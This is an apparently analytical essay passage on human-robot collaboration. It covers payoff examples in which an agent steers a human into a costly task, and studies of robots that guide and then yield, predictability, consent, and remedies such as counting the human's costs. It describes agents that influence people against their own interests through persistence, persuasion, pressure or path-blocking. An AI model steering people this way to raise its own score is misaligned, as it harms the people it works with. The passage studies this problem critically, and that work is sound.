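|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's score | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Human's payoff, c = 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Human's payoff, c = 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Human's payoff, c = 12 | −1 | −2 | 6 |

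When c is below 4, having the human always handle onions is best for both the human and the agent. When c is between 4 and 10, the human does better than when they tossed a coin, but would do better still by always plating. When c is above 10, the human does worse than with the coin toss. The agent chooses onions in all three cases because it compares a score of 10 with a score of 6, and neither score depends on c.

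When the human's cost of fetching is between 4 and 10, the agent can get the human to fetch just by continuing to plate. A human with a cost of 6 then gets 4 from fetching and 0 from plating, so they fetch. The human could also refuse to fetch until the agent adjusted, and would then get 6. The convention they end up with may depend on who holds out longer.

Above 10, a human who acted on their own payoff would not fetch, because fetching would leave them with less than zero and plating with zero. The human loses in this way only if they can't refuse, like an employee under orders, or don't notice the harm until later, as with a slowly developing injury.

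### What a score can omit

A score for finishing a task may ignore how much effort each partner makes. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) models a human and a robot that must reach their destinations without getting in each other's way. One parameter determines how they divide the effort. At 0.05, the human goes straight there and the robot takes a long way around. At 0.5, they share the effort more equally. Both arrive either way, so a score that counted only arrivals would be the same.

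A measure can also count some of the harm to people and miss the rest. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that robotic warehouses had 40 percent fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77 percent more non-severe injuries. A company that tracked only severe injuries would see an improvement. These figures don't show whether more regular work caused the extra injuries.

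The score is also a weak predictor of whether people like working with an agent. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 241 people each played the card game Hanabi with two of eight AI agents. Participants rated each agent on teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities. The correlation between a team's score and the person's rating was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when the researchers left out an agent that played at random. At 0.20, the score accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in ratings.

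A habit that works with one agent may also fail with other partners. *The Convention Gap* (2026) examined a cooperative game in which players give each other hints. People's plays failed 30.8 percent of the time after a hint from one AI partner, compared with about 8 percent after a hint from either of two others. A person who had learned to read one partner's hints might therefore misread another's, although the study did not test whether habits carry over.

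People may also value the freedom to change their minds partway through a task. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), people directed a robot arm with a joystick. They trusted the arm less when it always went to its own goal than when it gave way to people who insisted.

### When a robot should guide and when it should yield

The arm that gave way used a method that the same group had developed for tasks that a person and a robot do together. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) wanted a robot to lead people to a better strategy if they were willing to change, and otherwise to follow them.

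Their bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that people base their decisions on the last few interactions. If the robot appears to be following a different strategy, the person switches to it with probability α, called their adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own.

The robot has to estimate α during the task. It starts by treating the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, which gives a 50 percent chance that the person will switch. If the person sees the robot's strategy and keeps their own, the higher values become less likely, and the expected chance falls to 25 percent. After a second refusal it is about 17 percent. The robot keeps guiding as long as the likely gain from a better strategy outweighs the likely delay, and then yields.

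The robot can misread a person if it assumes their memory is too short. In a pilot study with 30 people, the robot assumed that they remembered only the last step. In 23 percent of cases, the person and the robot kept switching strategies at the same time, like two pedestrians trying to get past each other. When a person returned to their original strategy, the robot mistook this for willingness to follow its lead. The researchers then had the robot assume a memory of three steps.

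In the main experiment, 69 people worked online with a simulated robot to carry a table through a door. The robot could go through facing the door, which gave its sensors a better view, or facing away from it. If the two partners tried to turn the table in opposite directions, it did not move. The researchers started the table at an angle that made the robot's worse position look closer, to encourage people to prefer it. They excluded anyone who still preferred the better one.

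In the joystick experiment, 51 people each used the arm three times to clear two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle to pick up first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice in the robot's reward function. Only the robot moves the bottles, so a robot that maximized only the reward for each bottle would ignore the joystick. The researchers therefore subtracted a small amount of reward whenever the robot seemed to disagree with the person.

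Both experiments compared the method with a robot that always insisted on its own goal and a robot that adapted to the person's preference.

| Robot | People who finished the table task the robot's way | People who took the robot's bottle first at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Always insists | All | All |
| Guides, then yields to people who refuse | 57% | 12 of 16 |
| Adapts to the person's preference | 26% | 2 of 17 |

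In the final joystick trial, 9 of the 16 people with the guiding robot went for the robot's bottle. On average, the guiding robot earned more reward than the robot that followed people and less than the robot that always insisted.

People trusted the guiding robot more than the insistent one in both experiments. In the joystick task, the guiding robot's average trust rating was 3.94 out of 5, which did not differ significantly from the rating for the robot that followed people. In the table task, people rated the guiding robot no worse on trustworthiness and collaboration than the robot that learned their preference.

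The guiding robot thus led about half of the participants to act against their initial preference without a measurable loss of trust. But the researchers defined the better strategy by the robot's reward, and in the joystick task they chose a strategy that conflicted with what the person wanted. They did not measure how much people minded switching. Many participants probably had little reason to prefer one bottle or one way of carrying the table, so they would have lost little by switching. The results are weaker evidence about people with a strong reason for their choice.

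Nikolaidis and colleagues also had 43 people repeat the table task, with the robot starting afresh halfway through. In the first half, 47 percent adopted the robot's strategy, and all of them kept it in the second half. Only 13 percent of the others switched to it then, although their trust in the robot had risen after it yielded to them. People who initially trusted the robot more, or who were less confident in their own ability, were more likely to adopt its strategy. A person may therefore go along with the robot out of trust or self-doubt, even if its strategy doesn't suit them.

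Experience with the robot also affected what people did in a different task. Another 58 people carried the table with the robot and then had to pass it in a hallway, where it initially took the side they preferred. Of those who had insisted on their own way while carrying the table, 79 percent did so again in the hallway. Some said they expected the robot to give way as it had before. Of those who had followed the robot while carrying the table, only half followed it in the hallway. A robot that yields may therefore lead people to hold out longer next time.

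### What people want from a partner

People also benefit when an agent is predictable, because they have to plan around it. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tested this with 116 people who played Overcooked with three versions of the same agent. Before each round with one version, players could change settings to encourage or discourage two of the agent's behaviors, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. With another, they could see the settings but not change them, and with the third, the settings were hidden.

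At the same score, people rated the agent they could control as more effective and more enjoyable than the other two. Compared with the hidden version, it increased enjoyment about as much as delivering one more dish did. People were also most likely to choose the controllable agent for their final round.

Seeing the settings made the agent seem more predictable, but being able to change them did not make it seem any more so. People therefore preferred having control for reasons beyond predictability. Those who had chosen the settings themselves were also more disappointed when the agent seemed to depart from them, and marked it down more.

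In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one behavior and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this to mean that people were willing to give up some points for a more predictable agent. But the participants may instead have preferred one of the jobs for themselves.

The study is about the agent's predictability, not the human's. People who like a partner with fixed habits may still dislike having fixed habits themselves. In the kitchen with the private cost, a person with these controls could keep the agent on onions and do all the plating, which is the opposite of what the agent's score rewards.

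People do not always prefer a partner whose actions vary little. Siu and colleagues found that Hanabi agents with more varied actions tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.30, excluding the agent that played at random). They suggest that people would want a more repetitive partner in some other tasks, such as manufacturing. People also disliked obvious mistakes in Hanabi, and gave lower ratings to agents that more often discarded cards that were known to be playable.

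### Testing whether the human gains

To find out whether the human has gained, a designer can ask four questions, in this order:

1. Is the human better off than with an agent that does not influence them?
2. Is the human better off than with an agent that simply knows their plan in advance?
3. Is the human better off than under the convention they would choose?
4. Can the human leave the new arrangement cheaply?

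The comparison with an uninfluenced human comes first because an agent that fails it has made the human worse off, but passing it is not enough. For example, a human with a cost of 6 gets 2 points when they toss a coin and 4 when they always fetch, so the agent seems to have doubled their payoff.

Now suppose the human keeps tossing the coin but tells the agent the result. The pair averages 8 points, and the human's payoff is 8 − c/2. With a cost of 6, the human gets 5 points this way and 4 by always fetching, so they do better to keep tossing the coin. With a cost of 2, they get 7 points this way and 8 by always fetching, so switching to always fetching helps them.

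The comparison with the human's preferred convention shows how much the human gives up for the agent's score. With a cost of 6, always plating would give the human 6 points instead of 4. This comparison is harder outside an example, because people may not know which convention they prefer until they have tried both. The comparison with an informed agent avoids this difficulty, since people can keep working as they already do.

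The joystick experiment allows a rough version of the first two comparisons. One robot inferred people's goals from their joystick inputs and followed those inputs without trying to influence them. People with the guiding robot did not rate their trust or the collaboration significantly higher than people with this robot. The guiding robot improved the score, but the ratings provide no evidence that the people themselves gained.

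How much the human loses by leaving the convention depends on how the agent responds. Suppose a human with a cost of 6 has fetched for 20 rounds and then starts plating. If the agent predicts the human from all past rounds, the human must plate for 34 rounds before the agent starts to fetch. The pair earns nothing in those rounds, and the human gives up 4 points in each. The new convention gives the human only 2 more points per round, so the human gains from switching only if more than 102 rounds remain. If the agent changed jobs on request, the human could switch immediately and lose nothing.

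People also need to know that they can leave. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, a review of systems that build digital models of workers and machines, recommends that workers know when a robot is assisting them, what it is controlling and how to take back manual control. It warns that automation that does too much without explanation can make people less aware of what is happening. Taking back control could then become harder than it was in the first week.

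### Remedies and their objections

The most direct remedy is to include the human's losses in the agent's reward. An agent that maximized the team's score minus c would choose onions only if c was below 4, which is also when the human would choose them.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a household robot with an objective of this kind in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*. For each step of a task, the robot estimates how long it would need, including time lost to failures, and how long the person would need. It multiplies the person's time by a weight that reflects how much more the person's effort matters than the robot's, then divides the result by the probability that the person will agree to help.

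Suppose a step would take the robot 90 seconds and the person 20, and the person's time is weighted by 3. If the person always agrees to help, their weighted time is 60 seconds, so the robot asks for help. If they agree only half the time, the weighted time doubles to 120 seconds, so the robot does the step itself.

Eighteen people worked with this robot and with one that a language model directed. They completed 78 percent of tasks with the first robot and 28 percent with the second, and 78 percent of them preferred the first. They also did more of the steps themselves with the first robot, 40 percent compared with 18 percent. This was partly unavoidable because the robots could not do some steps, such as opening a package with scissors. The second robot often failed by trying to do such steps itself.

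Even with this remedy, the agent may measure the cost badly. Yu and colleagues' robot estimated human effort from a language model's guess at the time needed and the distance the person had to walk, and the researchers call these estimates crude. Time doesn't measure boredom, pain or dislike. The formula also gives more work to people who agree more readily, whether or not they mind it less. In the kitchen, an agent that estimated the cost at 2 when it was 6 would still choose onions.

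Asking for consent avoids some of this, because people can consider costs that the agent cannot measure. When the robot discussed the work with people, their acceptance of its requests rose from 55 to 86 percent. In one conversation, a person wanted the robot to open a package. The robot explained that it could not and offered to bring the scissors, and the person agreed to do the cutting. This looks like ordinary bargaining, but pressure or persuasion could also raise acceptance. An agent that maximized acceptance would not need to distinguish bargaining from pressure or persuasion.

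People may also consent before they know what an arrangement will be like, and the agent may benefit from asking early. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) simulates a robot carrying an object with a person who becomes more stubborn over time. The robot improved the team's performance by influencing the person's choice of path before the person became fully stubborn. Waiting until people's preferences have settled loses some of this benefit, but people who are asked at once may agree to something they will later dislike. Consent is therefore more convincing if the agent asks again after people have tried the arrangement and lets them withdraw.

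Designers can also limit the agent's influence, for example by penalizing changes in people's preferences or by forbidding tactics such as the path-blocking used by Hong and colleagues' agent. In the joystick experiment, the deduction for disagreement limited the robot's influence. The robot's preferred bottle was worth 11 points and the person's 10, and each step of clear disagreement deducted 0.32 points. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the robot could insist for three steps, but not four, and still gain if the person then switched. With a deduction of 0.10, it could insist for nine steps.

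Limits on influence can prevent changes that the human would welcome. A human with a cost of 2 gets 4 points by tossing a coin and 8 by always fetching, so a strict limit could leave them with half the points they could have had. It is also hard to write a rule that forbids only harmful tactics. In the table task, even the robot's mild attempt to guide the person blocked them, because turning the table one way stopped them from turning it the other. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where the people's actions show what they want. A robot could use this knowledge to help them or to compete against them.

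Another remedy is to let the human choose the convention, much as people chose the agent's settings in Overcooked. A human with a cost of 6 would then put the agent on onions, which would raise their own payoff from 4 to 6 but lower the team's score from 10 to 6. An employer who also gains a point for every point the team scores would object, but could pay the human 3 points per round to keep fetching. Each of them would then be 1 point better off than if the human plated. However, a human with a cost of 2, who would fetch without any payment, could claim a cost of 6 to get the 3 points. If the cost were 12, the human would want at least 8 points to fetch and the employer would gain only 4 from the fetching, so they could not agree on a payment.
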